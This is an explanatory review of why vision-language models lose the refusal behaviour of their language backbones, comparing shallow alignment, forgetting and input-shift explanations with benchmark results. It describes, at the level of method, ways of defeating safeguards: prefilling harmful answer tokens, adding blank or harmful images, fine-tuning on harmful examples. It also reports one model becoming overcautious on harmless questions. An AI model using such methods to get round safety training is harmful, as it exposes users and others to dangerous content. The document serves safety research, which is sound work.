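# Why vision-language models lose safety training: shallow alignment, forgetting or unfamiliar inputs

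## How vision-language models are built and how their safety loss is measured

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, or answer questions about a screenshot. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-handling component to a finished language model that already refuses harmful requests. The combined model then often answers requests that the language model alone would have refused. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, call the loss drastic and note that a blank or irrelevant picture can be enough to cause it. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and what developers should do about it depends on the cause.

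### From picture to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a weapon and asks how to make the object in the picture. A network called an image encoder first turns the photograph into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each tied roughly to one patch of the image. Many developers use a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, for this step.

A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its input consists of vectors that stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small network called the projector converts each image vector into the kind of vector the language model takes as input. In LLaVA, an open model used in much of the research, the projector has only two layers. The language model, called the backbone, then receives the converted image vectors and the vectors for the typed question as a single sequence. It processes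 this sequence much as it would text and writes its answer one token at a time. In this example, the typed words are harmless, and the backbone gets all its information about the weapon through the projector.

The backbone is a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes the vector at every position in the sequence. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of using the last token's hidden state to represent the whole request, since by that position the backbone has processed the picture and all the words. Many experiments on safety loss compare these last-token hidden states for requests with and without a picture.

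### What each round of training teaches

Developers train the language model to refuse harmful requests, using human judgements of which answers are better and examples from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. The model has to learn to decline dangerous requests without also declining harmless ones that resemble them. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* with the questions of how to shoot a person and how to shoot a photo. The language model takes only text at this stage, so its safety training contains no images.

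Vision-language training comes afterwards, usually in two stages. In the first, developers show the model large numbers of pictures with captions and adjust only the projector. The image encoder and the backbone stay frozen, meaning that their weights do not change. The training minimises

−log P(caption | converted image),

where P is the probability that the backbone assigns to the correct caption. A projector that makes the right caption more likely gets a lower score, and lower is better. When this stage ends, the backbone is still, weight for weight, the model that came out of safety training.

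The second stage changes that. Developers now train on instructions about images, with a sample answer for each, and minimise

−log P(answer | instruction, converted image).

In this stage, developers continue training the projector and now train the backbone too. Zong and colleagues list the usual tasks as answering questions about pictures, captioning, and finding the object that a phrase refers to, none of which involves refusing. Some developers update every weight in the backbone. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. Yang and colleagues describe the image encoder as also being trained in this stage, but other developers keep it frozen throughout.

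Some models use a different design. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision brings image information into the backbone through extra attention layers instead of placing it in the sequence of words. OpenAI and Google publish little about how they build their models, so findings about LLaVA may not fully apply to commercial systems.

### Counting refusals

The basic measure is the unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is a plain question. The refusal rate is the remaining share, so a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests has an unsafe rate of 20%. The safety gap is the difference in unsafe rate between harmful requests in text and the same requests with an image.

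Safety tests can produce hundreds or thousands of responses, so a program decides which ones count as refusals. The simplest method is keyword matching. Zong and colleagues keep a fixed list of refusal phrases and count a request as answered if the response contains none of them. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but it can count a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway, or as an answer when the model declines in words that are not on the list. They therefore also ran the responses through Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

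A classifier that labels responses as harmful or not is called a judge model. Yang and colleagues use one called Beaver-dam-7B, which was trained on human feedback about many categories of harm. Their unsafe rate is the number of responses the judge labels harmful, divided by the number of requests.

This is not quite the same as the share of requests answered, because a response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. It may be vague, confused, or harmless advice on the same subject. Zhang and colleagues ran LLaVA, with no added defence, on 1,000 harmful image requests from VLGuard, a dataset built by Zong and colleagues. One judge classified 8.42% of the responses as refusals, while another classified 94.80% as harmless. LLaVA's unsafe rate is therefore about 92% if every response that isn't a refusal counts as unsafe, but about 5% if only harmful responses do. Two papers can thus report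 very different unsafe rates for the same model without either being wrong, and comparing those rates is of little use without knowing what each judge measured.

### Where the harm sits

Benchmarks also differ in which part of the request carries the harm.

Each item in VLSafe pairs a harmful written request with an ordinary photograph. The harm is in the text, and without the photograph the request is of a kind that safety training covered. The extreme version of this test uses a blank image. HADES, the benchmark on which Yang and colleagues compared models, has 750 harmful written requests, but its pictures are related to the subject because its makers found them by searching for a keyword from each request. Tests that put the harm in the text are the cleanest way to isolate the effect of a picture, because the wording can stay exactly the same with and without it.

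In MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, the harmful content is in the picture. MM-SafetyBench typically pairs a picture, such as a photograph of a weapon, with an innocent-looking question, and it also supplies a text-only version of each request. FigStep presents a harmful instruction as an image of text, which the model has to read. Failures on these benchmarks are harder to interpret because the refusal behaviour may have broken down, or the model may not have recognised what the picture showed.

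SIUO, short for "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output", covers cases in which the image and the text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. For example, a photograph of two household cleaners calls for a warning when the user asks whether the two products would work better mixed. A model can fail such a test even if it still refuses harmful text requests as reliably as before, because it first has to recognize the danger. The safety gap is also hard to define for these cases, because there is no text version to compare against until someone describes the picture in words.

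These differences affect what each result can show about causes. If a model refuses less often when an irrelevant photograph is added, that is some evidence of how images affect safety training, while a poor score on SIUO may reflect weak reasoning more than lost safety training.

### How large the gap is now

Zhang and colleagues gave six models 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, each once as text and once as text with a picture. Theirs is the most useful recent measurement because it tests the same requests in both forms.

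| Model | Refused as text (%) | Refused with picture (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

Every model refuses less often when a picture is present, including the two commercial ones. The models differ more in the share of refusals they lose than in the percentage-point drop. LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-5.4-mini both drop by about 26 points, but LLaVA-NeXT had few refusals to begin with and loses 87% of them, while GPT-5.4-mini loses 31%. LLaVA-1.5 loses nearly all of its refusals. By that measure, the newer and stronger models have kept much more of their safety training, though none has kept all of it.

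Fewer refusals would be the right response if the picture versions were milder requests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions of each harmful request, and the models judged the intent to be the same in 97% and 98% of cases. They also had GPT-5.4-mini sort the answers that the four open models gave to picture requests. Between 83% and 98% of those answers addressed the harmful request at least in part, so the models had mostly understood the requests. This second check is weaker evidence because the sorting probably covered only a sample. The percentages for LLaVA-NeXT (25.00, 68.75 and 6.25) are exact sixteenths, which 933 answered requests cannot produce.

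The exact refusal rates should be treated with more caution. Later in the same paper, 772 of the 972 picture requests serve as a test set for defences, and LLaVA-1.5 with no defence refuses 25.39% of them, about 196 requests. In the table above, it refuses only six of all 972. Using fewer requests cannot explain that difference, so the scoring or the settings must have differed. The other open models' rates also change, some up and some down. On the second measurement, Llama-3.2-Vision refuses 61.25% of picture requests and Qwen2.5-VL refuses 36.53%. If the original text refusal rates are kept, the gap between text and pictures would shrink to 15 points for Llama-3.2-Vision, widen to 45 for Qwen2.5-VL, and be barely one point for LLaVA-NeXT. The gap is large for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision on either measurement, but its size could easily be off by ten points or more.

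### The newest commercial models

The strongest evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives results for requests that combine disallowed text and images in four categories. The score is the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's content policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, scored 99.9% on hate, 97.5% on extremism, 98.9% on self-harm and 98.6% on erotic content. At most 2.5% of responses in any category were unsafe, so the safety gap on these requests cannot be more than 2.5 points, whatever the model would score on text alone.

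The margin is wider when the models do less reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, covers new versions of the models at their lowest reasoning setting, which most everyday chats use. At that setting, Sol scored 95.0% on extremism and 92.3% on self-harm, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.0% and 90.9%. Self-harm had been the weak spot for some time. GPT-5.3 Instant, an older everyday model, scored 87.1% on it.

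OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra's image results as generally better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a statistically insignificant drop on hate. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna perform about as well as their predecessors, except on erotic content, where they do clearly better. Google publishes how scores change between versions but not the scores themselves. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a difference of 0.33 percentage points in image safety score from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which indicates stability but not how safe either model is.

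These numbers seem hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4-mini's 26-point fall, especially as the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 98.8% or better on all four of OpenAI's image tests. Size probably explains part of the difference. The measure certainly explains part, since OpenAI counts unsafe output while Zhang and colleagues count refusals, and a model can respond without refusing and still write nothing harmful. The requests also differ. OpenAI does not rerun its image requests as text, and its text tests use separate conversations chosen for their difficulty, so the cards can't be used to calculate a true safety gap. The cards do show that OpenAI's largest models can now have only a small gap on disallowed image requests in these four categories. Paired tests still show a substantial gap for smaller commercial models and for open ones.

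There are three competing explanations for the loss. The shallow alignment explanation is that safety training only changed superficial behaviour, such as the first few words of an answer, so a change as small as adding an image defeats it. The forgetting explanation is that vision-language training altered the weights on which refusals depended. The input shift explanation is that the model retains its refusal behaviour, but image inputs fall outside the range that triggers it.

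## What the three explanations claim and predict

The three explanations are easy to confuse because they predict the same visible failure, and evidence for one often fits another. Only shallow alignment is a claim about the backbone before any image training.

### Definitions that can be tested

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call a language model's safety alignment shallow if training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of its answers. Such a model has learned to open with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the rest of the refusal follows because text that starts this way usually goes on to refuse. If the answer opens differently, little prevents it from being harmful. A language-model backbone that begins to comply with a harmful request and then returns to refusing is not shallowly aligned in this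 sense. Researchers can measure alignment depth with text alone, but shallow alignment can explain the effect of images only if images or image training also disturb those opening words.

The test for forgetting compares answers to the same text requests before and after vision-language training, with no picture in either case. Zong and colleagues set up their comparison this way. The amount of forgetting is

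unsafe rate on text after training − unsafe rate on text before training.

If the difference is zero, the explanation is false for those requests. A positive difference means the model with the new weights refuses less, but it may still have the ability to refuse.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed that a model can largely lose access to an ability without losing the ability itself. They taught a language model facts about invented people and then trained it on new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of those questions, and the copies answered at least 96% of the other half correctly, which would have been impossible if the model had lost the facts.

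Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a mechanism for this in a similar setting. New training can shift the hidden states for all the old facts in one common direction, which stops the model from recalling those facts but keeps their hidden states distinct. Separate changes to individual facts build up more slowly and do lasting damage. Neither paper found its mechanism by studying refusals, but the same distinction applies to them. A backbone may still represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones but no longer use that difference to refuse, or it may have lost the difference. Both count as forgetting, because the weights have changed and the model also gets worse at refusing harmful text requests.

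For input shift, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, give a version that can be tested. Developers train the image encoder and the language model separately, so their vectors may cluster in different regions, and a picture may then move the hidden state away from the region where the backbone learned to refuse. They write the hidden state for a text request x with a picture as

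h(x, picture) = h\*(x, picture) + α[h(x, blank) − h(x)].

Here h\* is the hidden state the model would have if it took in the picture's information without an unwanted shift. The bracketed term estimates this shift as the change that a meaningless image causes, and α is its strength, from 0 to 1. The explanation fails if the finished model also answers the plain text request, or if cancelling the shift does not bring refusals back. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang and colleagues similarly ask whether the safety mechanism is missing or "intact but bypassed". *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) connects the idea to "mismatched generalization", Wei and colleagues' term for safety training that covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle.

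### Three models with the same unsafe rate

Suppose three vision-language models each answer 60% of harmful requests that come with a picture. Before vision-language training, each model's backbone answered 3% of the same requests when they were given as text. The first model has shallow alignment, so a picture is one of many small additions that can change the opening words of its reply. The second has forgotten its safety training, and the third has deep alignment but fails because of input shift.

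When each model receives the requests as plain text, the model that forgot its safety training still answers about 60% of them, because switching to text doesn't restore what its weights have lost. The model with input shift goes back to answering about 3%, and so does the shallowly aligned model, because nothing disturbs its opening words any more.

Restoring the original weights in each backbone, while keeping the images, improves only the model that forgot its safety training. The other two still answer about 60% of harmful requests, because the original backbone's alignment was just as shallow, or the backbone was just as unprepared for images, as it is now.

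In practice, this test would need a projector that works with the old backbone. One trained alongside the new backbone may produce vectors that the old one cannot process, and a model that cannot interpret its input can look safe. Using the projector from the first training stage avoids this, because the backbone was still frozen then. *SafeTune* (2026) reports a comparable repair of a text model. Training a small Llama model on medical consultations lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. Moving selected layers partway back towards their original weights raised refusals towards the old level and left medical accuracy almost unchanged. In a separate run, a cruder correction at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. A failed restoration is therefore weak evidence against forgetting.

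The final test forces each model to begin its answer with a refusal. All three will probably refuse, so the test is nearly useless for telling them apart. Qi and colleagues tried it on a version of Llama-2-7B that had received no safety training. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when the answer had to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". For a similar version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

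The plain-text and restored-weights tests identify the model that forgot, but they can't separate the shallow model from the one with input shift. Those two could be separated by making each begin its answer to a harmful text request with a few words of compliance. The model with input shift, which is deeply aligned, would return to refusing, while the shallow one would keep complying.

### What each explanation predicts

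| Measurement | Shallow alignment | Forgetting | Input shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate on text after vision-language training | Rises only if the training disturbed the opening words | Rises | Stays at the backbone's level |
| Effect of adding a blank image | Unsafe rate rises if the image disturbs the opening words | Little or none | Unsafe rate rises if the image pushes away from refusal |
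| Effect of keeping the backbone frozen | Helps only if training was the disturbance | Prevents the loss | Little; the safety gap remains |
| Examples needed to restore refusals | Few | Few if refusals are hidden, many if erased | Possibly few, but they must include images |

The text-only row gives the clearest test of forgetting. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-Chat's unsafe rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after vision-language training. Input shift alone cannot explain that rise, because the test included no images.

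A blank image seems to be an equally clear test of input shift, and the result on LLaVA-1.5-7B matches the prediction. Liu and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 1.91% with text alone, 56.87% with a blank image and 61.53% with the original photograph, so the mere presence of an image accounted for nearly all of the rise.

But a blank image can have the opposite effect on other models. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised the unsafe rate of Pixtral-12B, an open model, from 48% to 81%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to zero. Claude's refusal rate for harmless questions on sensitive subjects also rose from 12% to 63%, so the image seems to have made it more cautious without improving its judgement. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent open models and found that the effect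 of a blank image on refusals of harmful text ranged from a 7-point fall to a 10-point rise. The study used requests that models reliably refuse as text, so refusals of borderline requests might change more.

Unfamiliar inputs can evidently make a model either more or less likely to refuse. Input shift explains lost safety only where it makes refusal less likely, so researchers have to measure the direction of the effect for each model.

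Freezing the whole backbone rules out forgetting, so any safety loss that remains with pictures must have another cause. Lee and colleagues tried a partial version, freezing only layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-Chat, which earlier research had linked to refusals. The unsafe rate fell from 58.6% to 41.3% on text but only from 97.3% to 91.5% on image requests. The paper's main results give different starting rates, 54.4% and 96.2%. Measured from those, the improvements shrink to 13 and 5 points, but text still improves much more than images. This is the expected result if changed weights caused much of the text loss and something else caused most of the rest.

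The number of examples needed to repair a model is limited evidence about why it lost its safety training. Zheng and colleagues removed Llama-2-Chat's refusals by training it on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient. Training it on ten refusals then brought its safety score from 0% back to about 99%. In *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), training Llama 3 8B on harmful examples raised its unsafe rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and ten passes over a single refusal brought it down to zero. The weights had changed in both experiments, so repair with so few examples is compatible with forgetting. It is evidence only against the stronger claim that training erased refusals, and that evidence is inconclusive because the model might have learned to refuse again from scratch instead of recovering its old behavior.

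Comparing text-only safety examples with ones that include images could tell researchers more. Lee and colleagues gave one vision-language model extra safety training on text only, and its unsafe rate on image requests fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Safety training with images brought the rate down to 14.0%. This fits the input-shift explanation, but the image data also worked better on text requests (19.5% unsafe, against 40.9% after the text-only data), so it may just have been better training data.

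### Which explanations can be true together

Forgetting and input shift can each cause part of the loss. They conflict only in their extreme forms, because an image cannot bypass refusal behaviour that training has completely erased.

Shallow alignment is compatible with both, and a rough formula shows how:

unsafe rate ≈ P(answer does not open with a refusal) × P(model does not turn back after such an opening).

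The unsafe rate is roughly the probability that an answer starts by complying, multiplied by the probability that it then continues without turning back. This leaves out answers that open with a refusal and then help anyway. Forgetting and input shift mostly raise the first probability, while shallow alignment keeps the second one high. If a picture raises the first from 3% to 62%, a shallowly aligned backbone that turns back 5% of the time has an unsafe rate of 59%, while one that turns back 90% of the time has a rate of 6%.

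Shallow alignment may also make forgetting easier. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its unsafe rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) extends this argument to forgetting in general. If new training disturbs only the opening tokens, that would explain why a little training breaks old behaviour and a little more repairs it. Vision-language training is milder, though, because it consists mostly of harmless questions rather than examples that directly reward harmful answers.

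Palit and colleagues' mechanism suggests how harmless examples could still do damage. In their simplified model, training moves each old hidden state at a rate of

−α × (average error on the new examples),

where α is now the amount of structure that old and new inputs share. When the new answers are all of one type, the errors point the same way and the push is strong. Answers in vision-language training almost never open with a refusal, so by the same reasoning the training could push every request away from refusing. Their experiments used facts, so this remains a conjecture about refusals. If it is right, forgetting could also appear inside the model as a common shift of hidden states, and finding such a shift would not be enough to establish input shift. Researchers would have to check whether plain text requests had moved too.

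There is a good case for leaving out shallow alignment. Lee and colleagues report unsafe rates of 10.4% on text requests before vision-language training, and 54.4% on text requests and 96.2% on image requests afterwards. Changed weights account for 44 points of the rise and adding images for about 42, which leaves nothing for shallow alignment to explain. The same backbone also handles both kinds of request, so how deeply it was originally aligned cannot be why one kind fails more often. The 42 points are not a true measure of the safety gap, because the text and image benchmarks contain different requests, but better measurements would not change the argument.

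The objection is right about any single model, but it does not show that a more deeply aligned backbone would have suffered the same 86-point loss. To find out, researchers would have to give a shallowly aligned backbone and a deeply aligned one identical vision-language training. If both lost the same amount, shallow alignment would not help explain the loss. Until someone runs that test, it makes more sense to treat shallow alignment as a background condition that may worsen the effects of the other two causes than as a competing explanation.

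### When the model misreads the picture

A model may also answer a harmful request because it fails to recognize what the picture shows. If it mistakes a weapon for a tool, it may explain how to make it even if its safety training is intact. *One Modality to Forget Them All* cites evidence that vision-language models are worse at identifying unsafe concepts in pictures than in text.

This explanation and input shift both predict that the model will still refuse the request as plain text, and that restoring the backbone's weights will not help unless the old weights were better at interpreting pictures. Their predictions differ for a blank image. If the harm is entirely in the words, a blank image gives the model nothing to misread, so the rise that Liu and colleagues found on LLaVA must have another cause.

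Li and colleagues came closer to testing recognition by pairing harmful pictures with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the picture showed the harm as a scene, and 89.2% when it showed the harmful request as text. Both versions went through the image encoder and projector, so the presence of an image cannot explain the difference. The model may have failed to recognise the harm in the scenes, or it may have recognised it in a form that did not trigger its text-based refusals. The written version also states the harmful intent more explicitly. Checking what the model wrote can help show whether it recognised the harm, and most of the answers that Zhang and colleagues classified in *MMALIGNER* did address the harmful request. But a model can name an object correctly without recognising that it is dangerous.

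## Shallow alignment: was the safety training superficial from the start?

Researchers call safety training shallow for at least three reasons. It may have changed only the style and format of a model's answers. It may have changed only the first few tokens of an answer, which is what Qi and colleagues mean by "shallow". Or it may have tied refusals to surface features of a request, such as its first word, rather than to the harm in it. These faults can occur separately. For example, a model might recognise harm reliably but be unable to stop once it has begun to comply.

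### Style and format

The idea that alignment is mostly a matter of style comes from work on helpfulness. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows during pretraining on raw text, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. People rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

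Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to refuse a harmful or offensive request. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. If that held generally, refusing would be another habit of style that a model could learn from a few examples.

LIMA-style training seems to teach smaller models to write like an assistant, but not to refuse harmful requests. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama-2 with this kind of training in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 66% to 84% in the smaller version and from 80% to 82% in the larger one.

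Their main experiment measured how much of alignment a purely superficial change can reproduce. A language model computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state h by a matrix W. Chen and colleagues froze every other layer of an unaligned Llama-2 model and trained only a correction to this matrix,

scores = (W + ΔW) h,

so that the model's next-token probabilities came as close as possible to those of the aligned Llama-2-Chat. The correction can change which words the model chooses, but not how the earlier layers process the request. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the results were as follows.

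| Test | Unaligned | Output layer retrained | Fully aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench, %) | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths problems solved (%) | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 34 | 66 | 68 |

The new output layer removed every unsafe answer but recovered only about half of the gain in maths. The same model still answered maths problems, so it was not simply refusing everything. The unaligned model's hidden states must therefore have differed between harmful and ordinary requests before any safety training. This is worrying for vision-language models because a refusal that depends on reading the hidden state in one particular way could fail if an image shifted that state.

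AdvBench's requests are blatant, however, and are much easier to tell from maths problems than from harmless questions on sensitive subjects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that such evidence does not establish that later training affects only style.

The hypothesis is also hard to state precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

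C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }.

By one definition, adapting a model is superficial if a short program is enough to do it. On some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough, but the team found no principled cut-off for "short". The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, and did not include refusing requests. The original wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis is probably too strong for skills like these. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that 1,000 maths examples improved a model's maths far more than LIMA's 1,000 general ones.

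### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues' claim is narrower and easier to measure. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To find out where safety training had changed the model, they compared it with its unaligned base model at every position in an answer. Both models received the same harmful request x and the same first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, and each then assigned a probability to every possible next token v. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

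D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln[P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and it is large if the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 96%, and the base model gives it 30%. The divergence is

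0.96 × ln(0.96/0.30) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.70) ≈ 1.00.

Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives turning back a probability of 10%, and the base model gives it 5%. Now the divergence is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.02.

By this measure, training changed the opening about fifty times as much as the later position. The numbers are invented, but the curves that Qi and colleagues measured for Llama and Gemma models have the same shape, high over the first few tokens and much lower after that.

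Starting an answer with a refusal can make even a model with no safety training much less likely to answer harmfully. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin this way, the least effective of the five openings they tried still cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4%.

Safety training can rely on this as a shortcut. If it makes a harmful opening very unlikely, harmful answers almost never appear in ordinary testing, even if the model would finish any harmful answer it started. The usual training methods do little to teach the model to stop partway. People do not naturally write training examples that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model wrote itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

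Qi and colleagues tested how often Llama-2-7B-Chat would return to refusing after being given the beginning of a harmful answer. Its unsafe rate was 42.1% when it was given five tokens of the answer and 57.0% when it was given forty. They then trained the model further on 256 recovery examples. Half the time, the refusal in these examples came after the opening of a harmful answer, at a random point up to 100 tokens in. The unsafe rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's score for general usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, partly because the training mix included ordinary instructions.

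Another of their experiments is closer to vision-language training because it used harmless tasks. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its unsafe rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and training it to write database queries raised it to 15.4%. When they heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens of each answer and lightly penalised changes to later tokens, the rate was 3.2% in both cases, and performance on the two tasks dropped by less than two points. Most of the damage evidently came from changes to the opening tokens. But the same training without the penalty barely affected Gemma-1.1-7B, whose unsafe rate rose from 1.8% to at most 2.8%. Shallow alignment makes this kind of loss possible, but whether it happens depends on other factors.

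### Why training concentrates on the opening

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to how language models generate text. A model chooses each token in light of the ones before it, so it tends to continue whatever it has started. In their formal version, for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model predicts every next token of the training answer with

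P(next token | request, answer so far) > 1 − ε.

Training corrects a model in proportion to its error. If the model gives the right token a probability of p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p. A base model might give "I" a probability of 0.05 as the start of an answer to a harmful request, so the gradient is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.98, so the gradient is 0.02. Even though the training example contains a complete refusal, nearly all the correction goes to its opening. Lyu and colleagues proved that this concentration persists over repeated training steps, as long as the total change to the weights stays within a limit.

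They assume more than their data support. They measured how well Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B predict refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests, and they describe later-token probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At that probability, half the maximum gradient remains, so training on the later tokens should still change the model. The theory explains why training changes the opening of an answer most, but it explains less well why the rest would hardly change.

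An earlier account, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), attributes the concentration to position: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive more of the gradient. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples suggest that predictability matters more than position. A refusal fifty tokens into a harmful answer comes late, but it is also very unexpected. If a late position were the main obstacle, the model should learn slowly from such examples, yet 256 of them were enough.

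Lyu and colleagues also found that a safe opening does not guarantee a safe answer. When they inserted a short harmful passage into partly written refusals and let the model continue, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B produced harmful text more than 75% of the time. Recovery training like that proposed by Qi and colleagues helped less against these interruptions than against harmful text at the start of an answer. The trained Llama model's unsafe rate was 3.8% when the answer began with 25 harmful tokens and 18.4% when the same number interrupted a refusal. The opening strongly affects what follows partly because it is the only text the model has written so far, and more recent words can override it.

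### How shallow are newer models?

Llama-2 dates from 2023, but later models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 withstood more tokens, but after 100 it refused less than 25% of the time. Recovery training reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B with this training refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused almost none.

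Alignment depth also depends on how developers train. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log probability of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. The average reduction was 3.3 with the comparison method and 9.0 with a staged training method. If these are natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so even the comparison method affected tokens well past the start of the answer.

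*SAVeR²* (2026) likewise reports a high KL divergence throughout the responses of models trained to reason about safety. This is weaker evidence, because the divergence also rises if a model merely phrases its reasoning differently. A more direct test is whether the model still refuses after a harmful opening.

### Late objections in vision-language models

Vision-language models sometimes start to comply with a harmful request and refuse only after producing harmful content. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) call this delayed safety awareness in *The Safety Reminder*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B harmful requests from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench and recorded where in the answer each refusal appeared. As they allowed longer answers, the refusals clustered towards the end.

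The pattern is evidence for shallow alignment insofar as the opening has too much influence on the rest of the answer. By the time the model objects, the user already has the harmful content, although a keyword count over the whole answer could still classify it as a refusal. But the pattern is also evidence against the extreme version of the explanation, in which safety training affected only the first few tokens. Some of what the model learned about safety still affects the answer after the opening, since otherwise an objection would be unlikely to appear so much later.

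How much survives is less clear. A warning at the end of an answer may be a habit of phrasing, since assistants often close risky advice with a caveat. The delay may also be due more to the pictures than to shallow training. Tang and colleagues suggest that as the model writes, it puts information from the image into words, which makes the harm easier to recognise. In both of their benchmarks the harm is in the picture, so the delay would then be a form of input shift. Repeating the measurement on VLSafe, where the typed request is harmful from the start, would help to separate input shift from shallow training.

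Text-only models can also recognise harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* interrupted such models partway through harmful and harmless answers, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the hidden state there. A simple classifier told the two kinds of answer apart with more than 99.5% accuracy, and the difference became clearer as the answers got longer. Inserting the marker also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The models had information about the harm while they were complying, but did not act on it without the interruption.

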